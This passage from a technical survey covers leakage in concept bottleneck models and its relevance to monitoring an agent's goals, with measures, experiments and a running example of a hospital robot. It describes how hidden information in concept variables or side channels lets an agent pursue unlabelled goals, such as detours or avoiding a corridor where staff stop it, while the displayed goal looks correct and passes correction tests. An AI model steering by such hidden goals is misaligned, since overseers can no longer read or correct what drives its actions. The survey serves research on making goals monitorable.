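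### Comparing accuracy from true and predicted concepts

It is simpler to compare accuracies. Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, define leakage as

Λ = max(ACC_f − ACC_optimal, 0),

where ACC_f is the model's accuracy and ACC_optimal is the best accuracy that anyone could reach from the true concepts. At the junction, Λ is 100% − 80%, or 20 percentage points. They make an exception for models with a side channel, which can legitimately beat the limit set by the concepts.

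Λ can understate leakage when the variable contains mistakes. Suppose g gets the goal wrong in a random fifth of the moments, swapping 0.9 with 0.1 and 0.8 with 0.2. The best possible f can then predict only 80 of the 100 turns, no more than the true goal allows, so Λ is zero. The conditional measure is still 0.72 bits, because you can still tell from the value whether the short way is blocked.

Λ also depends heavily on how people made the labels. When Saralajew and colleagues trained classifiers on the annotators' labels for each bird photograph, the best one named 37.5% of the species correctly. A joint bottleneck trained with the same labels reached 58.2%, so Λ would be about 21 points. With the majority-vote labels, each species has a unique set of concepts, so the true concepts identify every species and Λ is zero for any model. Saralajew and colleagues treat the 37.5% as a rough reference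 point because the annotations contain errors and a model may detect degrees of a feature that a yes-or-no label can't record.

The LEAK score, from Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, avoids part of this problem by also testing small subsets of the concepts. It sorts the k concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the task, weakest first. For each ℓ from 1 to k, one linear classifier predicts the task from the true values of the first ℓ concepts, and another predicts it from the model's values for them. The score is

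LEAK = (1 / kZ) × Σ max(F₁,predicted(ℓ) − F₁,true(ℓ), 0).

F₁ is an accuracy measure that balances false alarms against misses. Z is one minus the average of F₁,true, so the maximum score is 1. Nearly irrelevant concepts should predict the task badly, so if the model's values for them predict it well, those values must contain other information. This can reveal leakage even when the full set of concepts determines the answer.

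LEAK's weakness is that its classifiers are linear. A linear classifier with a single variable can only divide that variable's scale at one point. At the junction, it could predict at most 90 of the 100 turns, so LEAK would be at most about 0.5, even though the variable determines every turn.

All the measures so far need true concept labels. Saralajew and colleagues also used two that don't. The encoding gap is the accuracy that a linear classifier reaches from the soft values, minus what it reaches from the rounded ones. The bypass gap is the model's own accuracy minus what the classifier reaches from the soft values. They compared an ordinary joint bottleneck with a concept embedding model, which gives f a whole vector for each concept instead of one number. With labels for each photograph, the gaps in percentage points were:

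| Model | Encoding gap | Bypass gap |
|---|---|---|
| Joint bottleneck | 5.1 | 1.0 |
| Concept embedding model | 13.5 | 15.3 |

A weak linear classifier doesn't explain the bypass gap. Saralajew and colleagues tested this by fitting the same kind of classifier to the embedding model's vectors. It reached 68.6%, compared with 67.5% for the model itself.

The encoding gap doesn't measure information that survives rounding. With majority-vote labels, the gap fell below one point for both models because the rounded concepts alone were enough to identify about 69% of the birds.

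### Task leakage and inter-concept leakage

The measures above don't always show what kind of information a variable is hiding. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, distinguishes two forms, using the mutual information I(A; B), which is how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B:

- Task leakage: I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y). The variable for concept i tells more about the output than the true concept does.
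- Inter-concept leakage: I(Ĉᵢ; Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ) for another concept j. The variable tells more about concept j than the true concept i does.

The robot would have inter-concept leakage if its "battery low" variable revealed more about the destination than the true battery level does. Some text versions of the paper show Cᵢ in both places in the second inequality, which could never hold because no variable can carry more information about Cᵢ than Cᵢ itself.

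*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) gives another definition, describing task leakage as I(Y; X | C) > 0, which means that the input contains information about the output that the concepts do not. By itself, this condition depends on the task and the choice of concepts, so even a model whose variables contain no hidden information could meet it.

Parisini and colleagues turn the two forms into scores. The concepts-task leakage score (CTL) for concept i is

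CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y)).

The interconcept leakage score (ICL) for concepts i and j is

ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ) / √(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ) / √(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ))).

Both scores range from 0 to 1, and a model's overall scores are averages over its concepts. ICL differs slightly from Espinosa Zarlenga's definition because it compares two predicted concepts with each other. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) divides both terms of ICL by the entropies of the predicted concepts, so its values can't be compared with those of Parisini and colleagues.

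At the junction, the exact value gives 1 bit about the turn and the true goal gives 0.28 bits, so CTL is 0.72. When g gets a fifth of the goals wrong, the value gives only 0.28 bits and CTL falls to zero, as Λ does. Unlike the conditional measure, CTL subtracts the information the variable loses by being inaccurate. CTL and ICL would also be zero for the code spread over two variables, because neither variable alone helps predict the wait or the other variable.

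Parisini and colleagues validated the scores in several ways. CTL and ICL were close to zero for models with hard values, and they distinguished pairs of models that had nearly the same accuracy but different leakage. The researchers also correlated the scores with the accuracy a model loses when f receives the true concepts. Across eight datasets, the correlation ranged from 0.49 to 0.84 for CTL and from 0.41 to 0.86 for ICL. These correlations support the scores, but the researchers warn that a model can leak without losing accuracy in this test, so the correlations can't show how well the scores detect such cases.

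Older scores did worse. The Oracle Impurity Score (OIS) trains small networks to predict each true concept from the variables for the other concepts, then compares the result with how well the true concepts predict one another. Its correlations ranged from −0.06 to 0.82, it changed a lot when the researchers repeated the measurement, and it was as high for some hard models as for leaky ones. The Niche Impurity Score (NIS), which covers groups of variables, was also high for hard models and tended to fall as leakage rose. Galliamov and colleagues used OIS and NIS to support their report of reduced leakage, which is another reason to doubt that report.

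More weight on the concept loss reduces leakage, according to the newer measures. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, a preliminary trial with trained joint bottlenecks gave lower leakage estimates at higher λ. Parisini and colleagues found the same with CTL and ICL, but the scores levelled off above zero, and at a higher value when f received raw scores than when it received probabilities. When λ was about 10 or more, some models failed to learn the task or their leakage rose again.

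A low score can also mean that a model is ignoring its concepts. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, trained four kinds of concept model to sort pictures of fictional robots into two types. In a single training run, CTL was 0.052 for an ordinary bottleneck, 0.098 for a concept embedding model, 0.108 for a probabilistic model and 0.002 for an energy-based model. The energy-based model's score suggests by far the least hidden information, but that model predicts the type directly from the image until somebody corrects a concept.

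In concept embedding models, subtracting the mutual information estimated for a yes-or-no label from that estimated for a vector gives a meaningless result, because the bias in the estimates depends on the number of dimensions. Parisini and colleagues therefore compared the vectors of different models. As concept supervision increased, leakage disappeared from the single probability that a person would read, but the vectors that f uses carried more information about other concepts. An overseer who measured leakage only in that probability would wrongly conclude that the model had improved.

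### What changes for an agent

These results all come from classifiers, which give one answer per example. For an agent, the overseer must decide which behaviour to use as y, and the next action is often a poor choice. The robot whose "pharmacy" value is 0.91 will wait at the charger on the way, but it may leave by the same corridor as when the value is 0.97, in which case a score computed against the next turn would be zero. The overseer would need to compare the variable with the whole episode, for instance by testing whether the variable predicts later stops and detours better than the true destination does.

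The number of trips also limits how much data there is. Readings within a trip are so similar that 10,000 time steps from 20 trips are much closer to 20 examples than to 10,000. The overseer should therefore fit the test model on some trips and evaluate it on others. Even then, a high score shows only that the information is present. The overseer needs intervention tests to find out whether f uses it.

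A robot's true goals are harder to label than bird species. When the robot misreads an order and acts on the misreading, a label copied from the order gives the wrong goal. The variable then predicts the route better than the label does, so the conditional measure counts accurate information about the goal as leakage. Labels based on where the robot ended up would fix this case but would be wrong for interrupted trips. The labelled trips must also include night shifts, or the score will miss a code that g uses only at night. On unlabelled trips, the overseer can still compute the encoding gap by using the robot's actions in place of the species.

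A score of zero means only that the chosen test model detected no hidden information. Since f may have learned to decode information that a simple classifier can't, the test model should be at least as flexible as f. The check that Saralajew and colleagues ran on their embedding model would work here too. It gives the test model everything that f receives and measures whether it can reproduce f's actions. If it can't, the test model is too weak to rule out hidden information.

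## When some goal concepts have no label

A hospital can label every training trip correctly and still leave out one of its robot's goals. Suppose the reward includes a small bonus for returning empty crates to the loading bay, and the robot has learned to fetch them from a ward store room when it has space on board. Nobody listed "collecting empties" as a concept, so it has no variable and no labels. The robot goes via the store room on a quarter of its pharmacy trips, but the screen shows "pharmacy" on all of them.

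*Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo et al., 2026) calls a concept set with a gap like this incomplete, defined as H(Y | C) > 0. Someone who knows the true value of every labelled concept C is still uncertain about the output Y. For the route of a pharmacy trip, this uncertainty is −0.25 log₂ 0.25 − 0.75 log₂ 0.75, or 0.81 bits. Some of the uncertainty may be chance, which no further label could remove. Espinosa Zarlenga therefore uses I(Y; X | C), the information about the output that the input X contains and the labelled concepts lack. If the load sensor and cameras determine whether the robot fetches crates, I(Y; X | C) is the full 0.81 bits, and a network given the input can learn to use that information.

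### What a strict bottleneck loses

In an example from Kalampalikis and colleagues, the loss can be calculated by counting. Their classifiers sorted small pictures of clothing into ten equally common classes using eight concepts, such as "clothes", "tops" and "shoes". T-shirts, pullovers and shirts have identical concept values, and so do sandals, trainers and ankle boots, so the concepts divide the classes into only six groups. Even someone who knows all the true concept values can name just one class per group correctly, which gives 60% accuracy. With three more concepts for the season, the true values identify all ten classes.

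An ordinary joint bottleneck reached 91.2% with the eight concepts, so about 31 points came from leakage. Kalampalikis and colleagues then restricted each class in a bottleneck to its relevant concepts, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, just below the limit. Espinosa Zarlenga also found that leakage improves accuracy when labels are incomplete. In bird classifiers trained on fewer and fewer concepts, the types of bottleneck that leak least lost the most accuracy.

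Espinosa Zarlenga doubts that labelling the missing concepts will usually work, because labels are expensive and nobody can list in advance every concept a task will need. Large pretrained models can supply labels cheaply, but only for concepts that people can put into words and the models can recognise, and classifiers built this way still tend to perform worse than unrestricted networks. The problem is probably worse for an agent's goals, because a robot can learn from reward to pursue things its designers never considered, of which collecting crates is a mild example.

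The hospital can at least check whether its labels leave out any goals. Kalampalikis and colleagues suggest training a separate classifier on the true concepts alone and measuring how far its accuracy falls below 100%. Here, the hospital would train the classifier to predict the robot's route on past trips from the labelled goals. The detours through the store room would show up as errors, but so would route changes caused by blocked corridors or anything else that isn't a goal.

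### Unlabelled units beside the labelled ones

The usual answer to incompleteness is a hybrid model, which gives f some extra units that no label constrains:

π(s) = f(g(s), z(s)).

Here g(s) holds the labelled concept estimates, as before, and z(s) is a side channel of free units, which training can use for whatever improves task performance. The unlabelled path in the tag policy was one such side channel. In the clothing experiment, a side channel raised accuracy from 57.1% to 92.4%, close to the 92.7% of an unrestricted network.

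A hybrid robot could therefore collect crates again, but part of its goal would now be encoded in units that nobody has named. The screen at the porters' desk would still correctly show "pharmacy". But the free units could also hold a second copy of the destination, and the robot might steer by that copy instead of the variable on the screen.

Kalampalikis and colleagues examined their side channel, which had one unit per class. The units for T-shirts, shirts and ankle boots varied a lot from image to image, while those for trousers and dresses, which the concepts already identify, hardly varied. The side channel was mostly supplying information that the concepts lacked. They could see this only because each unit belonged to one class, so the same check wouldn't work on a hybrid with hundreds of free units open to every class.

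### The case for benign leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that researchers should control leakage instead of trying to eliminate it. If the labelled concepts are incomplete, a model can be accurate only if the missing information reaches f somehow, so what matters is whether this spoils the labelled variables. On this view leakage is benign if it meets two conditions. For a hybrid model with free units Z, Verghese and colleagues write them as follows:

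- Sufficiency: I(Y; Z | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C). The free units carry all the information about the output that the labelled concepts lack.
- Localisation: I(Y; Ĉᵢ | Z, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ), where C₋ᵢ stands for all the labelled concepts except i. The variable for concept i adds as much to the model's other variables as the true concept adds to the other true concepts.

Localisation rules out a second copy of the destination in the free units. If they held one, the destination variable would add almost nothing to what they already encode, and the left side would be close to zero.

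To encourage both properties, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a full-intervention loss to training. It is the task loss after every concept estimate has given way to its true value c:

L_int = E[L_y(f(c, z(x)), y)].

When f is optimal, the average loss equals the remaining uncertainty about the output, H(Y | C, Z) = H(Y | C) − I(Y; Z | C). Training cannot change H(Y | C), so it can lower the loss only by raising I(Y; Z | C), the information that sufficiency requires. The proof assumes a cross-entropy loss, an f flexible enough to be optimal, and corrections that do not change the free units.

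Nothing in L_int enforces localisation. Espinosa Zarlenga expects it as a by-product, because networks tend to learn simple solutions before complicated ones. Once training supplies the true destination in its own variable, copying the destination into the free units is extra work for no gain. One experiment supports this. It took a network with no concept loss at all and, during training, overwrote 22 units near its output with the true values of 22 bird concepts. The units' own outputs came to track those concepts, with a mean AUC of 80.8%. (AUC is a measure of how well a score separates "yes" from "no", where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect.)

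L_int does not reduce the need for labels, though. The network in that experiment had no concept loss, but training still used the true value of all 22 concepts for every photograph. In this form, L_int could not use a trip with labels for only some of the concepts. A robot also has no correct answer y at each step, so engineers would have to use the reinforcement learning loss instead. All the evidence so far comes from classifiers.

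The main test used bird photographs with labels for 22 of the usual 112 concepts. An independently trained strict bottleneck classified 47.6% of the species correctly. A hybrid with 500 free units and L_int classified 73.3% correctly, and its mean concept AUC was almost as high, at 93.65% against 93.90%. Correcting several concepts by hand raised the hybrid's accuracy above that of the strict model with all 22 corrected. Without L_int, a large hybrid gained nothing from corrections on these 22 concepts, although it could benefit when all 112 had labels.

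Espinosa Zarlenga also checked whether the two models use the concepts in the same way. Both have a linear f, which gives every unit a weight for each species, so their five largest weights can be compared. On average, 4.31 of the hybrid's top five were also in the strict model's top five. Two strict models with different random seeds shared 4.45, and a hybrid trained without L_int shared only 2.01 with the strict model. Since the hybrid had 522 units to choose from, this is good evidence that it relies on the labelled concepts much as the strict model does.

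The size of a weight is weaker evidence of influence for the free units. No label fixes their scale, so a small weight can have a large effect, and 500 small contributions can outweigh five large ones. The hybrid was 26 points more accurate than the strict model, but its concept estimates were no better, which suggests that the extra accuracy came from the free units.

Espinosa Zarlenga concedes that a user can't fully reconstruct the reasoning of such a model, but regards this as unavoidable with any incomplete concept set, whether the model leaks or not. On this view, both models give partial explanations, and the hybrid is far more accurate. This is fair if an explanation has to account for why the right answer is right. But an overseer needs to know what the decision is based on, and the strict model is better for that. If it passes on hard values, the display contains everything that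 f uses. A strict robot would be less useful, but the porters would know what it was doing, because it could not fetch crates on some pharmacy trips and skip them on others when the displayed values were the same.

### When a correction makes the decision worse

Verghese and colleagues, who include Espinosa Zarlenga, tested whether the two conditions really make leakage benign. They measured intervention harm, the rise in task error after someone corrects concept variables to their true values. If R_S is the average task loss after correcting the concepts in a set S, with the free units held fixed, the harm is

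η(S) = R_S − R_∅,

where R_∅ is the loss with no corrections. A positive value means that the corrections made things worse. They call it endpoint harm if S contains every labelled concept and partial harm if it contains only some. The joint x-ray model that Koh and colleagues trained with λ at 0.01 showed a small endpoint harm.

By their theorem, the harm can be arbitrarily large even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds arbitrarily closely. Suppose, in a version of their construction with the robot, that one labelled variable records whether a parcel goes to ward 5 or ward 6, and the unlabelled goal is whether to collect crates. The free unit is 1 for "ward 5, collect" and "ward 6, don't collect", and 0 for the other two combinations, so f has to compare it with the ward variable to find out whether to collect. This comparison gives the right answer even when g has misread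 the ward, because g used the same mistaken ward to set the free unit.

Now a porter notices the mistake and changes the ward from 5 to 6. The free unit stays at 1, which means "collect" when the ward is 5 but "don't collect" when the ward is 6. The robot goes to the right ward but fails to collect the crates.

In the proof, an error in the labelled concept adds 1 to the loss and an error in the unlabelled one adds b². If g misreads the ward on 1% of trips and b is 10, correcting every mistake raises the average loss from 0.01 to 1. Yet the free unit is only 0.08 bits short of the 1 bit that sufficiency requires. As the error rate falls, this shortfall approaches zero, and a larger b can then make the harm as large as desired.

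The theorem is a stronger objection to the two conditions than to L_int. Training with L_int would discourage this particular code, because f gets the crates wrong whenever training replaces a misread ward with the true one. A free unit that stored "collect" would avoid that loss. But L_int trains f only on cases where every concept has its true value, and a busy porter will correct the destination and leave the rest, which gives f a mixture of corrected and uncorrected values that L_int has not prepared it for.

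Verghese and colleagues first tested this on artificial data with five labelled concepts and between two and fifteen unlabelled ones. They trained 10,500 small hybrid models and corrected the five concepts in all 120 possible orders. Without L_int or any other protection, 84% of these correction paths were harmful. As the unlabelled concepts became more important to the task, endpoint harm and the share of harmful paths rose, but the worst partial harm did not. L_int turned endpoint harm into a benefit, but some partial corrections were still harmful.

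They therefore added a monotonic loss, which penalises any single correction that raises the task loss:

L_mono = E[max(0, ℓ(S ∪ {i}) − ℓ(S))].

Here ℓ(S) is the loss on one example after correcting the concepts in S, and i is one more concept to correct. There are too many combinations to try them all, so training samples a few at random for each batch. The penalty can change f and the free units but does not directly affect the concept estimates, because the model could otherwise lower the penalty by distorting those estimates. On the artificial data, adding L_mono to L_int cut the largest partial harm by up to 99.7%, but L_mono alone was less effective than L_int against endpoint harm.

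The second test used bird photographs. Verghese and colleagues drew 80 sets of 50 concepts from the 312 available and trained three hybrids on each set, with 32 free units. They then corrected the concepts in 512 random orders. The harm, measured in the classifier's cross-entropy loss, was greater for less complete concept sets. L_int changed the average endpoint harm from 0.0198 to −0.0019, but on 91.2% of the correction paths the loss was at some point higher than with no corrections. Adding L_mono reduced this share to 51.4% and the average largest partial harm from 0.0054 to 0.0004. Species accuracy was about 78% in all three versions.

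The 91.2% figure is less alarming than it sounds, because a path counted as harmful if the loss rose by more than a hundred-millionth at any intermediate point. A rise of 0.0054 means the typical probability given to the correct species fell by about half a per cent. But these losses are averages over more than 2,000 test photographs, and a correction that is harmless on average can still do serious damage in a single case, such as when an overseer stops a robot carrying a controlled drug.

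The protection also made the concept estimates slightly less accurate. Their mean squared error rose from 0.141 to 0.156 with L_int, and L_mono lowered it only to 0.146. Both losses also need true concept values. L_mono can in principle use an example with labels for just a few concepts, because it needs labels only for the concepts being corrected, but every photograph in these experiments had all its labels.

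Verghese and colleagues suggest that harm arises because a correction changes the concept variable but not the free units, which leaves f with a combination it never saw in training. Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, address this directly by letting a correction update the free units too. Their model treats the raw scores of the concepts and the free units as draws from one joint normal distribution, whose means and covariances depend on the input. If someone sets the concept scores to new values z_c′, the expected scores of the free units move from μ_r to

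μ_r + Σ_rc Σ_cc⁻¹ (z_c′ − μ_c).

Here μ_c is the model's own estimate of the concept scores, Σ_cc contains the covariances among the concepts, and Σ_rc contains those between the free units and the concepts. When a porter changes the destination, the method therefore changes the free units that are correlated with it and leaves uncorrelated ones as they were. In the two-ward example, the free unit has no overall correlation with the ward, but the two are perfectly related on any one trip. Because the covariances depend on the input, the method could in principle repair that case too.

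Marcou and colleagues tested the model on birds with 22 concepts and animals with 9, using 20 free units. They report that it is more accurate than competing models on the incomplete sets and that corrections still work. They also use a version of L_int in training, and they describe the unlabelled pathway as inscrutable and prone to leakage. Their free units pass only zeros and ones to f, so 20 of them can carry at most 20 bits. This is a tighter limit than 500 real numbers would impose, but 20 bits are more than enough for an extra goal.

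### A goal can survive every correction

This line of work aims to make corrections safe, but a model can be safe to correct without having readable goals. In *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, Debot and Marra (2025) point out that a model can respond well to corrections because it relies heavily on its concepts, while its side channel still carries a lot of information about the task.

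Suppose the hybrid robot has one free unit that stores only "collecting empties", and f uses it together with the destination. If a porter changes the destination from "pharmacy" to "charger", the robot drives to the charger. Corrections never do harm, and the destination variable is accurate and contains nothing hidden. Sufficiency and localisation both hold. But the robot still visits the store room whenever the free unit is on, and nobody at the desk can see why. If the robot's unlabelled goal were instead to avoid a corridor where staff often stop it, it would pass the same tests equally well.

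L_int encourages this outcome because it rewards the free units for carrying everything the labelled concepts lack, including any unlabelled part of the goal. This may be harmless to the person making corrections, but it violates the requirement that a faithfully monitorable goal have no side channel around its readout. Unlike with leakage inside the destination variable, though, the overseer knows which units to distrust.

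In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues reject side channels for this reason. They use no unlabelled units and try to recover the lost accuracy by training f to imitate the outputs of an unrestricted classifier. Imitation can help f make better use of the concept values, but it can't supply information that those values don't contain. If the concepts are incomplete, any accuracy beyond their limit has to come from leakage in the real-valued scores. Such scores can carry a lot of information. Tapli and colleagues show that earlier bottlenecks built only from linear steps recognised over 85% of the pictures in a 100-class collection even when the "concepts" were random strings of letters. They add a non-linear layer so that accuracy depends on which concepts the designers choose.

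### How far decisions rest on the side channel

Debot and Marra measure reliance on a side channel by switching it off. They replace the free units with a fixed value that doesn't depend on the input, such as their average over the training data, and see how often the decision stays the same. This share is the Sidechannel Independence Score:

SIS = P(decision with the free units = decision without them).

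A score of 100% means the free units never changed a decision. On 1,000 independent examples, the error bound Debot and Marra use gives a margin of about 4 percentage points, although they state 2. They also round the concept estimates to hard values, because a model could otherwise score well by encoding extra information in the concept variables instead of the free units.

They applied the score to several kinds of hybrid classifier, on photographs of faces and on pairs of handwritten digits that the model had to add. Models trained only for accuracy had low scores, even on the digits, where the concepts identify the digit in each image and so determine the sum. Training did not discourage use of the side channel, so the models used it even though they didn't need it. A hospital that labelled every relevant concept would therefore still have to check whether its robot was relying on free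 units.

Some models need the side channel because f is too simple, even when the concepts contain all the information. Suppose the answer is "yes" when exactly one of two concepts is true. No weighted sum of the two concepts gives the right answer, so a linear f needs help from the free units. They can compute "first but not second" and "second but not first", and f only has to add them up. On the digit task, models with a linear f were accurate when they depended on the side channel and inaccurate when they didn't. A simple f is easier to inspect, but more of the decision may then happen in units that nobody can read.

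Debot and Marra also turned the score into a training penalty on the difference between the two modes. With enough concepts and a flexible f, models then reached high accuracy without using the side channel. With incomplete concepts, designers could choose how much accuracy to give up to rely on it less. The loss was sometimes small. On the face tasks, the most accurate linear model scored 84.75% with the penalty and 84.94% without it. For the task of judging whether someone looks young, the penalty moved the largest weights from unnamed units to concepts such as grey hair. It also made models respond better to corrections. So reducing reliance on the side channel helps with corrections, but a model can be made safe to correct without relying on the side channel any less.

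Two other approaches do not capture what this score measures. The first removes all information about the labelled concepts from the side channel, but information about unlabelled goals can remain there. The second, a completeness score from Havasi and colleagues, compares how much the concepts reveal about the output with how much the concepts and input reveal together. This score can be a perfect 1 even when the model uses none of the labelled concepts. Debot and Marra describe a linear model whose concept weights are all zero and whose decision depends on one free unit. Its completeness score is 1 if that unit contains only information that the concepts also contain.

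For an agent, the score could be misleading because most steps involve no real choice. Suppose a pharmacy trip passes twenty junctions, and a turn at one particular junction takes the robot to the store room. If a free unit causes that turn on a quarter of trips, switching the unit off changes one decision in eighty, so the score is 98.75% even though the unit controls every detour. As with the leakage scores, it is better to compare whole routes, or only the junctions where different goals lead to different turns.

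Kalampalikis and colleagues use a different measure, Concept Channel Importance (CCI), which divides the credit for a model's predictions between its concepts and its side channel. The concepts' credit is the average of how much they reduce the loss when f has nothing else and when f already has the side channel. CCI is the concepts' share of the total credit, and Kalampalikis and colleagues recommend keeping it above 0.5. They also shuffled each channel's values between images and measured the drop in the model's accuracy, given here in percentage points.

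| Images | Labelled concepts | CCI | Loss from shuffling concepts | Loss from shuffling side channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing, incomplete | 8 | 0.80 | 59 | 35 |
| Clothing, complete | 11 | 0.94 | 72 | 3 |
| Birds | 112 | 0.96 | 72 | 1 |
| Faces | 7 | 0.92 | 30 | 1 |

The incomplete clothing model has a CCI of 0.80, well above the recommended minimum of 0.5. But without proper values in its side channel, it loses 35 points of accuracy, about as much as it gained from having one. A threshold of 0.5 is therefore far too lenient for an overseer, because a model can rely mainly on its concepts while a third of its answers still depend on the side channel.

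The same experiments also tested switching the side channel off at random during training to discourage reliance on it. With complete concepts, this raised CCI and slightly lowered accuracy. With the incomplete clothing concepts, the model stayed about as accurate as an unrestricted network even when the side channel was off almost all the time, so it had still learned to use the channel when it was on. Debot and Marra tried this kind of dropout on faces and found that their own penalty reduced reliance further.

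Kalampalikis and colleagues also removed bird concepts a group at a time. Accuracy hardly changed until more than 55% of them were gone, because the side channel made up for the loss, but CCI fell throughout. When training switched the side channel off only 10% of the time, CCI dropped below 0.5 once about 40% of the concepts were missing. When training switched it off 80% of the time, CCI stayed above 0.5 with only a tenth of the concepts left. A hospital that judged its labels by how well the robot delivers parcels would not notice the robot relying more on its side channel.

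Switching off the side channel is also useful after training. The robot could use its free units on ordinary trips and run without them when it carries a controlled drug. On those trips it would ignore the crates and perhaps take a slower route, but with hard concept values, its every decision would depend only on variables the screen can show. Engineers would have to train for this mode, because an f that has always had the free units may behave badly without them.

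## How few labels teach an accurate concept

Even if the hospital has listed every goal that matters, nobody can label every step of every trip. The tag-playing robots' training needs the true concepts at every step. Ye and colleagues adapted it to single agents in five simple games, where it used 1 to 15 million labelled states per game. Their own method, LICORICE, earned practically the same reward with 300 to 5,000. The older method needed 2,000 to 13,000 times as many labels.

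Each label covers a whole state. In the game DoorKey, for instance, an annotator records the values of 12 concepts per state, so 300 labels contain 3,600 values.

### How LICORICE spends its labels

LICORICE divides its labels equally between a few rounds, each with four steps.

1. The current policy plays the game. The method keeps each state with a probability of 0.1 or less, until it has a pool four to ten times as large as the round's share of the labels.
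2. Five concept networks train from scratch on the labels collected so far. An annotator labels the states in the pool on which the five disagree most, one batch at a time, and the networks retrain after each batch.
3. The policy's own concept network, g, trains on all the labels.
4. g stays frozen while f learns from reward. The improved policy then starts the next round.

The first step thins out near-duplicates, because consecutive states look almost the same and labelling them all would mostly repeat the same answers. In DoorKey, each of two rounds chose 150 states from a pool of 1,500, drawn from about 15,000 steps of play.

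For a concept with categories, the disagreement score of a state s is

α(s) = 1 − max_c (1/N) Σᵢ [g̃ᵢ(s) = c].

N is the number of networks and g̃ᵢ(s) is network i's answer. The square bracket is 1 if that answer is c and 0 otherwise, so α is the share of networks that do not give the most common answer. If three networks answer "ward 5" and two answer "ward 6", α is 0.4. For numerical concepts, such as speed, the score is the variance of the five answers.

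The score misses mistakes that all the networks share, because it measures only their disagreement. If the hospital's first labels all come from day shifts, the five networks might confuse the same two wards at night, and the score would not lead LICORICE to request labels for them.

The agent balances a pole on a cart in PixelCartPole, fetches a key to open a door in DoorKey, and avoids moving balls in DynamicObstacles. Boxing and Pong are Atari games. The table gives reward as a share of the reward a policy earned when given the true concepts. It also shows the results when the agent got the same number of labels at random points.

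| Game | Labels, LICORICE | Labels, older method | Reward | Concept error | Reward, random labels | Concept error, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelCartPole | 500 | 4 million | 100% | 0.02 | 34% | 0.07 |
| DoorKey | 300 | 4 million | 99% | 5% | 89% | 27% |
| DynamicObstacles | 300 | 1 million | 99% | 0% | 98% | 2% |
| Boxing | 3,000 | 15 million | 100% | 5% | 96% | 14% |
| Pong | 5,000 | 10 million | 100% | 24% | 94% | 60% |

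PixelCartPole's concepts are numbers, so its error is mean squared error. In Boxing, a position counts as correct if it is within five pixels of the true one. The older method's error was close to zero everywhere.

Ye and colleagues also removed one component at a time in every game except Pong, and the component that mattered most varied by game. With a single round of labelling, the reward fell to 53% in PixelCartPole but stayed at 99% in DoorKey. Without thinning, the reward in DoorKey fell to 78% and the concept error rose from 5% to 20%, while Boxing hardly changed. Without the disagreement score, the average reward in DynamicObstacles fell to 58%, although the concepts were still perfect. That average is a poor guide to a typical run because the five runs varied so much.

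In Pong, the reward was a poor guide to how accurately the agent had learned its concepts. With 1,000 labels, the agent earned 99% of the maximum reward even though 65% of its concept values were wrong. The error fell to 43% with 3,000 labels and 24% with 5,000. Strict scoring may explain part of this mismatch, because Pong's concepts have between 88 and 704 possible values and a ball position one pixel off counts as wrong. But f also learns from g's estimates, so it could have adapted to g's consistent mistakes, as the robot does when it undoes a swap of wards 5 and 6.

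Ye and colleagues set their label budgets mainly by reward. They added labels until the agent earned 99% of the maximum reward. In Pong alone, they also continued until the concept error was below 25%. Stopping based on reward might end labelling long before the agent's concepts are accurate. They also chose the number of rounds partly by concept error, and measuring that error requires true labels that the budgets don't include.

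### What the five games leave open

Most of the concepts in these games are positions, directions and speeds, or whether a door is open. An annotator can check them in one or a few frames. "Heading for the charger" is harder to label, because a frame of the shared corridor looks the same whatever the destination. A few hundred labels might be enough for a destination that the dispatcher's system already records. If an annotator has to infer the goal from behaviour, each label may require watching a whole trip, and more labels will be wrong.

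*Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (2025) deals more directly with goals, because its concepts feed a reward model, which learns from people's preferences how to score an outcome. It also selects labels more finely than LICORICE, requesting a label for one concept of one example at a time. It chooses a label because the model's prediction of that concept is uncertain, because the concept has a large influence on the predicted reward, or because the label should reduce the model's uncertainty most. The hospital could similarly request a destination label for one trip and a battery label for another.

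Ye and colleagues report reward, concept error and the effect of correcting concepts, but no measure of leakage. Their training removes one cause of leakage, because the reward can't reshape g. In the four games with categories, f also receives only the most probable category, so it can't use small differences between soft values. In PixelCartPole, f receives g's raw numbers, which could carry extra information. The hospital's robot could have the same problem if it used this training but passed on probabilities, as the parity experiment showed.

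### Labels from machines

Ye and colleagues also tried GPT-4o, a 2024 model that takes images and text, as the annotator. Agents trained on its labels earned 83% of the maximum reward in DoorKey and 88% in DynamicObstacles, but only 6% in PixelCartPole, 22% in Boxing and 13% in Pong. In PixelCartPole, GPT-4o could read the cart's position and the pole's angle but not their speeds, which require comparing several frames. In Pong, it got the ball's position wrong at least 98% of the time.

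Where the labels were usable, the trained agent was about as inaccurate as its annotator. In DoorKey, GPT-4o gave the wrong value 30% of the time and the agent 31%. In DynamicObstacles, both were wrong 13% of the time, and increasing the number of labels from 200 to 300 made no difference. Extra labels can average out random errors, but not mistakes that the annotator makes consistently. GPT-4o got some simple facts wrong, such as whether the door in DoorKey was open, on which it erred 38% of the time.

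More recently, *ConceptTree* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had better results on a real robot arm. It used GPT-5.1 to label images of four household jobs, including heating bread and making coffee. The team recorded five demonstrations of each job and kept the first 50 frames of every step. GPT-5.1 labelled only the first of these frames, or 35 to 55 images per job, and the other 49 got the same labels. A decision tree then used the concepts to choose the next step, such as "close the microwave".

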